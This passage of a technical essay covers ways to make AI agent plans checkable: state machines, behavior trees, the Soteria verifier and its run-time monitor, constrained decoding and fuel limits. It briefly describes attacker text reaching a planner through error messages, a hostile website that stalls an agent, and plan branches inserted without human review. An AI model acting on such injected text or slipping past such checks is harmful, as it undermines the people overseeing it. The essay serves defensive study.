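    for invoice in invoices:
        if get_order(invoice.order_number).amount == invoice.total:
            found.append(invoice)
    return found
```

Repairing the rejected plan is safe because it has not called any tools. Other missing features cause errors only when execution reaches them. For example, Monty functions have no `__name__` attribute, so a plan that pays an invoice and then writes `settle.__name__` to a log can fail after the payment. If the model corrects that line and runs the whole plan again, it may pay the invoice twice. Monty and the smolagents executor can both keep variables between runs, so the model could submit only the remaining steps, but it has to work out which ones those are.

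Execution errors can also contain an attacker's text. If a plan converts an invoice total to a number with `int(invoice.total_text)` and the supplier has written a sentence in that field, Python's error message quotes the sentence. A planner that reads the message to repair the plan then reads the supplier's text. SPA prevents this by never returning errors to the planner. Messages from the syntax filter don't have this problem on a first draft, because they depend only on the plan, which the planner wrote before any tool result arrived.

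## State machines and behavior trees

To find out what a Python plan might do next, a reader has to follow its loops, branches and function calls. A state machine instead lists its states and every possible move between them. This one handles a single invoice:

| State | Action | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Look up the order | Amounts agree, total at most $1,000 | Paying |
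| | | Amounts agree, total above $1,000 | Asking |
| | | Amounts differ | Skipped |
| Asking | Ask the manager | She approves | Paying |
| | | She refuses | Skipped |
| Paying | Call `pay` | Payment succeeds | Paid |
| | | Bank unavailable | Waiting |
| Waiting | Wait 60 seconds | The minute is over | Paying |

The machine starts in Matching and stops at Paid or Skipped. It cannot do arithmetic, so ordinary code outside it compares the amounts and reports which event occurred. The current state is its only memory, so it cannot count failed payments. If the bank never recovers, the machine moves between Paying and Waiting forever, even though its list of states is finite. To make it stop after five attempts, a planner would have to write five numbered copies of Paying.

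### Checking every path

A checker can find every state a machine can reach by starting at the first state and following each transition once. The work grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, here six and eight. The search covers all possible runs, including endless ones. It assumes any listed event can happen, so it may include a state that never occurs in practice, but it cannot miss one that does.

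The same search can show whether the plan pays any invoice above $1,000 without approval. The checker removes the two legitimate transitions to Paying, one for small invoices and one for approved invoices. It then searches again from Matching and reaches only Asking and Skipped. Every route to a first payment therefore uses one of the removed transitions, so the plan obeys the rule.

The computation needed for checking rises steeply when several machines run side by side, because the checker may have to consider every combination of their states. Ten machines with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combinations, which take nearly three hours to visit at a million a second. With twenty such machines, it would take more than three million years. Engineers call this state explosion. Variables cause it too, since a single 32-bit number multiplies the number of states by about 4.3 billion.

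A checker can often avoid the problem by examining one machine at a time. The approval rule concerns each invoice separately, so one search is enough for all forty. But whether forty payments could overdraw a shared account depends on all the machines together, and forty machines with six states each have about 10³¹ combinations of states.

### One tick of a behavior tree

Game developers invented behavior trees to control the characters in computer games, and robotics engineers later adopted them. A controller sends a signal called a tick through the tree at short intervals, starting from the top. Each node that receives the tick returns Success, Failure or Running, which means that its work has started but not finished. There are four basic types of node:

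- A condition tests something and returns Success or Failure.
- An action does something and can return any of the three values.
- A sequence ticks its children in order. It stops at the first one that returns Failure or Running and returns the same value. If they all succeed, it returns Success.
- A fallback also ticks its children in order, but it stops at the first Success or Running. It returns Failure only if they all fail.

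The invoice plan could look like this, with each node's children indented below it:

```
Fallback
  Paid?                     (condition)
  Sequence
    Amounts match?          (condition)
    Fallback
      At most $1,000?       (condition)
      Approved?             (condition)
      Ask manager           (action)
    Pay                     (action)
```

For a new invoice of $1,500 that matches its order, the first tick goes as follows:

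| Node | Result |
|---|---|
| Paid? | Failure, so the top fallback tries the sequence |
| Amounts match? | Success, so the sequence continues |
| At most $1,000? | Failure |
| Approved? | Failure |
| Ask manager | Sends the question and returns Running |
| Inner fallback, sequence, top fallback | Each returns Running |

The tick ends without reaching Pay, and the next tick starts again from the top. Once the manager has approved, "Approved?" returns Success and the sequence goes on to Pay.

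Rechecking the conditions on every tick lets the tree respond to changes. If a clerk amends the order while the manager is deciding, the amounts no longer match at the next tick, and the tree does not pay. The state machine has already left Matching, so it would pay as soon as the manager approved.

A tick visits each of the nine nodes at most once, so it ends if the actions return promptly, but the controller may keep sending ticks forever.

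### What memory adds

*An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) compares formats by the actions they can choose in response to a series of inputs. A plain behavior tree always makes the same choice when its current inputs are the same. It therefore cannot express "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever", because if the first input recurs, the tree has to choose A again. A machine with two states can, so plain trees are strictly less expressive than state machines.

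The invoice tree avoids this limit because another system records the manager's approval. Biggar and colleagues argue that conditions that depend on the past make a tree harder to read, because its structure doesn't show where the information comes from.

Some behavior trees have nodes with memory. A sequence with memory skips children that have already succeeded until the whole sequence finishes or fails. Another node returns Success permanently once its child has succeeded. Biggar and colleagues proved that these nodes make trees more expressive, but still less expressive than state machines. Their counterexample is a machine that moves among three actions. When one action fails, a tree that imitates the machine fails as a whole, which resets its sequences with memory. The tree must then start again from its first action, while the machine goes on to a different one. The nodes that return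 Success permanently don't help, because each can change only once, and after a long enough series of inputs they have all changed.

Behavior trees become as expressive as state machines if their nodes can read and write a shared variable. The variable holds the number of the current state, and the tree has one branch for each state. This removes most of the benefit of using a tree, because the order of the branches no longer means anything and nobody can understand one branch without the others. Biggar and colleagues recommend drawing the state machine instead.

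Their result assumes that the variable has a fixed number of possible values. If nodes could add to, subtract from and test two whole numbers of unlimited size, the tree would be Turing-complete, because the ticks run it in an endless loop. No checker could then determine, for every such tree, whether it would reach Pay.

### How robotics projects use both formats

*Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) searched GitHub for projects that use five common software libraries. It found 2,507 state machines in 620 projects and 658 behavior trees in 169, and examined 75 of each. The state machines averaged nine states. The trees averaged 26 nodes, partly because a tree also needs nodes to control the order of work. Searching nine states is trivial, so the computation needed to check machines of this size is rarely an obstacle.

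A bigger problem is that the models leave out some of the program's logic. Ghzouli and colleagues found that most of the trees were so entangled with ordinary C++ or Python that the two were virtually impossible to separate. A checker that reads only the tree would miss whatever that code does. Developers were more likely to keep logic in the tree if they had a graphical editor. Decorators, which modify another node's result, for example by retrying the node, made up 19% of control nodes in the library with an editor and 6% in the one without.

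Shared memory also caused practical problems. As trees grew, nodes accidentally overwrote each other's values, and the libraries' developers later added ways to limit which nodes can see a value.

### Behavior trees and state machines written by language models

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) tests whether a coding agent can write behavior trees for a robot it has never seen. The agent first gets a list of skills and permitted node types from the robot's software. After the agent writes a tree, a checker tests whether it uses only these skills and node types, with valid settings. The checker returns any errors to the agent, which can retry up to five times. In some tests, the agent also received templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn.

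The results for 110 simulated tasks, such as finding bread and putting it on a table, were:

| Model | Templates | Valid at first attempt | Task completed | Never valid | Failed while running | Finished without reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 108 | 101 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 106 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 97 | 55 | 5 | 37 | 13 |
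| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 99 | 91 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

Without templates, Gemma failed 55 tasks, and in 50 of them its tree had passed the checker. Many of these trees included an impossible action, such as picking up an object while already holding one. Tasks that needed a fallback were hardest. When the robot had to search two places and then put the object somewhere, Gemma completed none of the 12 tasks without templates and seven with them.

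The checker also could not determine whether a tree did what the user had asked. When Salfity and colleagues requested ten tasks the simulated robot had no skill for, Sonnet declined seven and Gemma five. In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task. For instance, when asked to call a lift, it might send the robot to wait at the lift.

Small models that run on the robot have more trouble with the format. *ORDER* (2026), a benchmark for robots, criticises existing systems for letting models write trees as free text, which produces trees that don't compile. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, trained a model with only 1 billion parameters on 5,204 example trees and added a checker that rejects malformed trees and unknown actions. The model completed 90.38% of 52 simulated tasks without an example in the prompt and 98.07% with one, more than the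 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. If an action fails and the tree cannot recover, the model generates a replacement branch. The system checks this branch and inserts it while the robot is working, so a person who approved the original tree would not have seen it.

State machines may be easier for language models to write than behavior trees. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that states and explicit transitions are closer to ordinary language than ticks are. On navigation tasks, the paper's system produced working plans more often than the first BTGenBot did, especially without examples. That test did not include BTGenBot-2.

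Another approach has the model choose among existing behaviors. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) reports an overall success rate of 96% for this approach, over 20 scenarios with ten runs each. It also reports average success rates of 92% to 95% for the three stages of a task. A task that needs all three stages cannot succeed more often than any one of them, so the figures must use different definitions of success.

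### Soteria's plan language

Soteria, which checks plans with the verifier Dafny, represents them as state machines with variables. The planner writes each state as a short function that can call one tool and then jumps to another state with `goto`. A plan ends in an accepting state if it has completed the task, or in a halting state if it cannot safely continue. Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, so an accepted plan cannot jump between states forever. Plans can still repeat work over a collection with a `for_each` step.

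The faulty plan for cancelling a flight looks like this in simplified notation:

```
look_up:    booking = call(get_booking, id)           goto check_age
check_age:  hours = call(hours_since, booking.made)   goto decide
decide:     if hours <= 24                            goto cancel
            else                                      goto refuse
cancel:     call(cancel_booking, id)                  goto done

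accepting: done        halting: refuse
```

The plan lacks the required check for flights already flown. Soteria follows each path and logs the tool calls in order, with their inputs and results. On the path to `refuse`, the log contains no cancellation, so the plan obeys the rule. On the path to `done`, the log contains one cancellation and no flown check, so Dafny cannot prove that the plan obeys the rule. The planner can repair the plan by adding a state after `look_up` that checks whether the customer has flown and, if so, goes to `refuse`.

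A simple reachability search could find that the check is missing, but it could not confirm that the check concerned the same booking or that the plan acted on the result. Those conditions depend on the values of variables, so Soteria needs a theorem prover. Soteria can also check where a value came from, such as whether a refund amount depends on data from a booking lookup.

The plan can leave steps that need judgement to a language model, whose answer must meet a stated condition. In one example, the model selects flights, and the condition requires at least one flight and enough seats on each. Dafny assumes the condition holds. When the plan runs, Soteria tests the model's answer against the condition, asks again if the answer fails, and halts after a limited number of failed attempts. The proof covers only the condition, so the model could still choose an expensive flight.

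### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They wrote 98 rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and broke no rules. This table compares Soteria's success rate with that of the best of four alternatives, which were an agent with no added safeguards and three systems that check actions at run time:

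| Model | Airline: Soteria / best alternative | Retail: Soteria / best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria / best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

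Soteria broke no rules on any task, but this is less impressive than it sounds because its run-time monitor enforces the same rules used for scoring. Neither the monitor nor the score accounts for rules that nobody wrote down. He et al. also corrected and added rules while reviewing the results. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 18.6% of tasks under Soteria, compared with 30.2% without safeguards if broken rules are ignored.

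Checking plans in advance contributed less than the monitor did. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Rules broken | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the run-time monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

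Verification alone doesn't prevent every violation. The executing model can stray from the plan, and if the planner runs out of retries, Soteria may run a plan that has passed only some of the checks. Soteria's strict mode requires a fully verified plan and blocks every call the plan doesn't allow next, even a harmless lookup the user requested.

Checking a plan before it runs helps enforce rules about what must happen later. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a forbidden call but cannot make the agent read the file, whereas Soteria can reject a plan that omits this step. Reusable sub-plans, which Soteria verifies separately, made compliant plans easier to write. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed every check, compared with 38 of 60 without.

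Soteria's advantage over the best alternative is also uncertain for some models. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec broke an average of 4.4 rules per run, while Soteria broke none.

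Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which makes it expensive for customer service. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without safeguards. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

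## Forcing a model's output into the language with a grammar

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar, which is a set of rules that defines which texts belong to a language. This prevents the planner from writing some bad plans, whereas a checker rejects a bad plan after the planner has written it.

### Choosing one token at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In constrained decoding, a parser also reads the text so far and works out which tokens could come next in a valid plan. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the rest by their total, *Z*, so that they add up to 1:

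new probability = old probability / *Z*

This tiny grammar allows four plans:

```
plan → call | "repeat" "5" call
call → "pay" | "ask"
```

A plan makes one call, or tries one up to five times, and generation stops when the plan is complete. The model has a vocabulary of five tokens, with these probabilities at the first step:

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
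| `repeat` | 60% | Yes | 66.7% |
| `pay` | 20% | Yes | 22.2% |
| `ask` | 10% | Yes | 11.1% |
| `forever` | 6% | No | 0% |
| `5` | 4% | No | 0% |

The permitted tokens total 90%, so the software divides each by 0.9. Suppose it picks `repeat`. The model then assigns 90% to `forever` and 2% to `5`, but the grammar permits only `5`, so the software raises its probability to 100%. At the third step, the model assigns 80% to `pay` and 10% to `ask`, which the software rescales to 88.9% and 11.1%. The most likely result is `repeat 5 pay`, although without the grammar the model would probably have written an endless retry.

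Masking guarantees only that some valid plan begins with the text generated so far. The model may reach its token limit before finishing the plan, so the interpreter still has to check that the plan is complete.

### Fitting the parser to the model's tokens

A model's tokens rarely line up with a grammar's symbols. A model might write `pay(invoice)` as the tokens `pay`, `(inv`, `oice` and `)`. The second token contains the opening bracket, which is a whole symbol, and part of the name `invoice`. The parser therefore has to handle tokens that cover several symbols or stop in the middle of one.

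Checking tokens against the grammar also has to be fast, because a vocabulary can contain over 100,000 of them. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that if an Earley parser, a general-purpose method, checks each token separately, the worst-case time per step grows with the vocabulary size multiplied by the cube of the text's length.

The engine XGrammar does most of this work in advance by sorting tokens into those that are always valid at a given point in the grammar, those that never are, and those that depend on the wider context. Only the last group needs checking while the model writes. *XGrammar* (2024) reports mask times per token of under 40 microseconds for JSON and under 200 microseconds for XML and a language based on Python. For a model that writes 100 tokens a second, 200 microseconds would add 2% to the time per token.

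Preparing in advance is awkward if the grammar changes, for example when an agent gains a new tool. *XGrammar-2* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the original engine. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) uses the parser's stack, which records unfinished rules, and works out beforehand which stack contents allow each token. A single pass through the stack then finds all the valid tokens. Generation is almost as fast as without a grammar, but the preparation must be done separately for each combination of grammar and vocabulary.

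Engines can also have bugs. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which presents a simpler engine written in 800 lines of Python, reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect output. A system that relies on a restriction for safety should therefore also check the finished plan.

### What a grammar can enforce

A grammar for invoice plans can leave out `while` and function definitions, which removes endless loops and recursion. It can list `pay`, `get_order` and the other tools as the only names a plan may call. It can also limit how deeply loops nest, with a separate rule for each level:

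```
block2 → call | "for" name "in" name ":" block1
block1 → call | "for" name "in" name ":" block0
block0 → call
```

A plan that starts from `block2` can nest loops at most two deep. This rules out the three-loop matching plan that made a billion calls, but two nested loops over 1,000 items each still make a million calls.

Most engines use context-free grammars, in which each rule applies regardless of the surrounding text. Such a grammar can match brackets, but it cannot check that a plan defines each variable before using it, unless the designer limits the possible names. Without that limit, the grammar accepts a plan that calculates `total` and then pays `totl`. Checking that a recursive call receives a smaller input, or that a plan's resource use stays below a limit for lists of a given size, needs a separate analysis. The grammar can also accept a plan that pays every invoice without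 looking up its order.

### Formal-LLM

A context-free grammar can track types if there are only a few. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Formal-LLM*, used this to plan sequences of image and text tools. In simplified form, two of their rules are:

```
text  → classify image
image → colorize image | input
```

Their software turns the grammar into a pushdown automaton, a state machine with a stack. The stack records which inputs the plan still has to supply. The automaton works backwards from the result. If a user wants the names of the objects in a grey photograph, it starts with `text`. Once the model has chosen `classify`, the plan needs an image, and the automaton allows `colorize` or the original photograph. The software lists these options in plain English, and the model picks one. Because the software doesn't mask tokens, the method works with models whose probabilities are not public.

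Each tool may appear only once, which keeps plans finite but can lead to dead ends. At a dead end, the automaton returns to the last step with an untried option.

With GPT-4, the share of valid plans was 53% with a plain prompt, 76% with examples and 100% with the automaton. Quality improved much less, with the average score rising from 0.466 with examples to 0.491 with the automaton. On tasks with text answers, the average score fell from 0.631 to 0.510.

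### Type-constrained generation

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended constrained decoding to the type rules of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. A grammar would accept `, 10)` next. Their type checker rejects it, searches for operations that turn a number into text, and permits `.toString()`. An ordinary type checker cannot do this because it checks only complete programs, so Mündler and colleagues built one that determines whether an unfinished program can still become a correctly typed one.

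In tests of six open models on two sets of short programming tasks, type constraints reduced the number of new programs that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. Perfectly enforcing syntax alone would have reduced it by 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, and the median time per task rose by 39% and 52%.

To get these results, the researchers let the model write freely first and applied the constraints only if the program failed to compile, because the checker covered only part of TypeScript. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) used the same six models but applied the constraints from the first token. In nearly every test, free generation produced more correct programs than constrained generation. Qwen-2.5-32B, for instance, solved 82.3% of one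 set of tasks freely and 72.3% under constraint at the lowest randomness setting.

The checker blocked valid programs, such as those that call a function defined further down. When it blocked the model's most likely continuation, the model went on to generate improbable text and sometimes hit the time or token limit. In a separate test of syntax rules, a complete checker raised the number of correct programs by between 2.5% for a large model and 54% for a small one, while incomplete checkers lowered it by up to 97%.

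The designers of a small plan language can write a grammar that covers it exactly. But a model trained mostly on ordinary Python may still start writing constructs that the language lacks. Biagiola and colleagues found that further training on programs that a checker accepts reduced time-outs by 53% to 73%.

### The dispute over reasoning quality

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they must answer in formats such as JSON. Dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. Asking for JSON changes the prompt, and masking changes how the software picks tokens, so a fair test has to separate the two.

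Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did so with six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, fell by 59 points on mathematics when a grammar forced it to write XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers had trained it for structured output only in JSON. The grammar of a new plan language will be just as unfamiliar to a model, so the language's designer should test for the same failure.

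Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*. They tested open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. On one task, masking raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 23.1% to 88.9% when the model had to reason and answer inside JSON.

The two papers score malformed answers differently. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer, so they measured reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it departed at all from the requested format, even if the only fault was a standard code-block marker around the JSON. Much of their gain with JSON therefore comes from answers that became readable. This strict scoring suits agents that get only one attempt, since an interpreter cannot run a malformed plan.

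The amount of structure requested also affects accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) asked commercial models for JSON without masking. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% with a long, detailed JSON template. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because it ran out of tokens, and scored 84.0% with four times the token limit. Its accuracy did not fall when the template had a single field for reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but this difference could be due to chance.

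Removing the space for reasoning can lower scores far more. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 56.3% in free text, 58.7% with one reasoning field and 17.0% when the template allowed only the answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the resulting risk for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the final output. CRANE (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding rules for free reasoning to a restrictive grammar. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve only a narrow class of problems. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for two, but it roughly doubled token use.

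The 2026 evidence suggests that masking itself usually does little harm to performance if the model knows the format and can reason first. None of these reasoning tests required a complete agent plan, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to code or function calls.

### Masking or retrying

The alternative is to let the model write freely, check the plan and try again if it is invalid. The two methods can favour different plans even when they use the same model and grammar. For the five-token example, the chances are:

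| Plan | One free attempt | Masking | Free attempts until one is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay` | 20% | 22% | 64% |
| `ask` | 10% | 11% | 32% |
| `repeat 5 pay` | 1% | 59% | 3% |
| `repeat 5 ask` | 0.1% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Invalid | 69% | 0% | 0% |

Masking made `repeat` likely at the first step, even though the model would almost always follow it with `forever`. Retrying discards those endless plans and keeps the model's relative probabilities for the valid ones. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to produce the probabilities in the last column without generating all the failures. Lee and colleagues explain that computing these probabilities exactly is impractical, so existing methods approximate them.

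Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for the same prompt and reasoning, masking makes a correct answer at least as likely as it is in one free attempt, provided that the grammar allows that answer. The table is consistent with this, since masking makes every valid plan more likely. But if the right plan is `pay`, retrying finds it nearly three times as often as masking does, after an average of 3.2 attempts. If the bank is unreliable and the right plan is `repeat 5 pay`, masking finds it far more often than retrying does.

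Retrying also works with any model and any checker, including checkers that calculate costs or trace secret data. But a model may use up its attempts without producing a valid plan, as Gemma 4 did on a few of the robot tasks. When Mündler and colleagues returned faulty programs and their compiler errors to the models, Gemma 2 2B fixed 33.5% of the compilation failures on one set of tasks, and Qwen2.5 32B fixed about 88%. Type constraints during the repair raised these figures to 56.4% and about 96%.

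## Retrying, polling and the loop around the plan

A language in which every plan ends cannot directly express "retry the payment until it works", "wait until the manager answers" or "search until you find a solution". The planner has to add a limit to each instruction or leave the repetition to software outside the plan.

### Choosing a limit

If each payment attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

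1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the invoice plan's five attempts give a single invoice an 83% chance of being paid, and 13 attempts give it a 99% chance. With forty invoices and 13 attempts each, the chance that every payment goes through is only 68%. Raising it to 99% takes 24 attempts per invoice.

However, failed requests to a bank are rarely independent. If the service is down for an hour, 13 attempts at one-minute intervals all fail. Programmers therefore often double the wait after each failure. If the first wait is one minute, the same 13 attempts are spread over about 68 hours.

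Waiting for the manager works in a similar way. A plan that checks for her reply every hour for 30 days needs 720 checks:

```python
def wait_for_reply(invoice):
    for check in range(720):
        reply = read_reply(invoice)
        if reply != "none yet":
            return reply
        wait(3600)
    return "no answer"
```

If the plan handles forty invoices one after another and the manager never replies, it takes more than three years to finish. A better plan sends all forty questions first and checks for all the missing replies on each pass. It makes at most 28,800 checks and ends after 30 days.

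Searches are harder to limit. Turner found that rewriting the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers, meant building in a limit on the distance from one prime to the next. Mathematicians have proved that there is always a prime between *n* and 2*n* if *n* is greater than 1, which provides a suitable limit. For other searches, nobody knows a limit. For example, nobody knows whether there is an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. A plan that looks for one has to stop at an arbitrary point, and failing to find one by then doesn't rule out a larger one.

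### Fuel

The interpreter can instead set a single limit for the whole run. This small evaluator does so with fuel:

```haskell
run fuel  (Finish result)  = Finished result
run 0     plan             = OutOfFuel plan
run (n+1) (Call tool next) = run n (next (perform tool))
```

A plan is either `Finish` with a result, or `Call` with a tool request and a function `next`, which turns the tool's reply into the rest of the plan. The evaluator uses the first equation that fits. It returns the result of a finished plan, stops if no fuel is left, and otherwise uses one unit of fuel to make a tool call. It always ends if the tools reply, because each call reduces the remaining fuel.

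The evaluator can run the endless retry:

```haskell
retry invoice = Call (pay invoice) (\reply ->
    if reply == Paid then Finish Done else retry invoice)
```

Suppose the bank fails twice and then accepts the payment. With three units of fuel, the run returns `Finished Done`. With two, it returns `OutOfFuel` and the remaining plan, which the operator can resume with more fuel.

McBride observes that if a computation reaches a result with some amount of fuel, it reaches the same result with more. With tool calls, this holds only if the tools give the same replies. He also points out that the operator can keep adding fuel, as happens when an agent asks its user whether to continue after every batch of steps. The programming language Idris offers McBride's method as a library. According to Idris' *Data.Recursion.Free*, the library runs a recursive program for a while, or to completion if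 the programmer can prove that it ends.

Ethereum, a network of computers that run shared programs called smart contracts, charges for computation in units of gas, a weighted form of fuel. In Ethereum's original price list, an addition cost 3 units, storing a new value cost 20,000 and a simple transfer of currency cost 21,000. The sender of a transaction sets a maximum amount of gas. Without this limit, Ethereum's machine language would be Turing-complete. If the gas runs out, the network undoes all the transaction's changes, but the sender still pays for the gas.

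### Running out halfway through a payment

Ethereum can undo a transaction because the network holds all the records the transaction changes. An agent's interpreter usually has no such control over the outside world.

Suppose each invoice needs three tool calls that each use one unit of fuel: `pay`, `record_payment` to update the company's accounts, and `notify_supplier`. A run with 100 units completes 33 invoices and uses its last unit on the 34th payment. The supplier has the money, but the accounts still list that invoice as unpaid, so the next run may pay it again.

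A database can roll back an unfinished group of changes, which restores the state before they began. This works if all the changes are in the same database, but not for a payment that has already left the bank. The plan then needs compensation, an action that offsets the first one, such as requesting a refund. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described long transactions of this kind in 1987 and called them sagas. Compensation may not restore the original position, since the supplier could refuse the refund.

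Compensation also uses fuel, so the interpreter has to keep some in reserve. If the plan can request a refund up to five times after `record_payment` fails, one invoice can take seven calls. An interpreter that starts a payment only when at least seven units remain would complete 32 invoices, then stop with four units unused and every payment recorded.

Sometimes it is unclear whether there is anything to undo. If the connection breaks after the bank receives a payment order, the plan receives only an error. Many payment services let the sender attach a unique reference and ignore repeated orders with the same reference, so the payment is safe to retry.

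### Endless programs made of steps that end

Some programs, such as operating systems, should never stop. When someone raised this as an objection to total programming in *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded*, a 2007 mailing-list discussion, an advocate replied that an operating system is "supposed to remain responsive". Turner's rule for codata, or potentially infinite data, similarly requires each item in a stream to arrive in finite time. Atkey and McBride call this property productivity in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*.

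A language that treats plans as codata can accept the `retry` plan above, because each recursive use of `retry` comes after a `Call`. The plan always produces its next request in finite time. This property, called productivity, doesn't guarantee success, because the plan may keep producing payment requests forever without paying the invoice.

Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, devised a type for computations that may never finish, now usually called the delay type. A value of this type is either a result or one more step followed by another delayed value. A computation that returns 7 after two steps is `later (later (now 7))`, and an endless one is `later` repeated forever. *Normalization by Evaluation in the Delay Monad* (2014) explains that after any number of `later` steps, an observer still cannot know whether a `now` will follow. However, the program running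 the computation regains control after each step and can stop it.

An interpreter also has to handle other effects, such as errors and stored data. *What Monads Can and Cannot Do with a Few Extra Pages* (2023) proves that some effects combine with the delay type in a standard way and others do not.

Capretta also proved how much power endless repetition adds. He started with a language that has functions, data types and choices between cases, but no recursion. A step function in this language takes a value and returns either a final result or a new value to continue from. He then added one rule, which applies the step function again and again until it returns a result. The language with this rule is Turing-complete. For example, this step function searches for the first number that passes a test:

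```haskell
step y = if test y then Result y else Again (y + 1)
```

Each step checks one number and ends. If no number passes, the repetition never does.

### Retries that should succeed eventually

Researchers in automated planning study problems where an action can have several outcomes and the agent sees which one occurred. A solution, called a policy, assigns an action to each state. Researchers distinguish between policies that always reach the goal and policies that reach it unless bad outcomes keep recurring forever.

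*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. A policy is strong if every possible run reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps. A policy is strong cyclic if the goal remains reachable from every state the policy can lead to. The state machine for invoices is strong cyclic, because an invoice in Paying or Waiting can still reach Paid. It isn't strong, because an invoice can move between those two states forever.

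A checker can test this by working backwards from the final states and marking every state that can reach one. Suppose the designer adds a state called Closed for when the supplier has closed its bank account, and from there the machine can only retry the payment and fail. The search never marks Closed, so the checker rejects the policy until the designer adds a transition that can lead to a final state, such as asking a person for new account details.

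A strong cyclic policy reaches its goal if outcomes are fair, meaning that if a state recurs forever, so does each of its possible outcomes. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that strong cyclic policies are exactly those whose fair runs all reach the goal. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong policies as winning strategies against an adversary, and strong cyclic policies as winning strategies against nature. An agent that reads websites may face an adversary, since an attacker who controls a page can reply "try again later" every time.

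Rodriguez and colleagues also describe SIEVE, an existing test that checks whether a policy's loops use something up. SIEVE removes a transition between states if it lowers a quantity that no transition on the way back raises. It repeats this until it can remove no more, then accepts the policy if no cycles remain. For example, SIEVE breaks the cycle between Paying and Waiting if each payment attempt lowers the number of attempts left, but if Waiting resets that number, the cycle remains and SIEVE rejects the policy.

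### Termination with probability one

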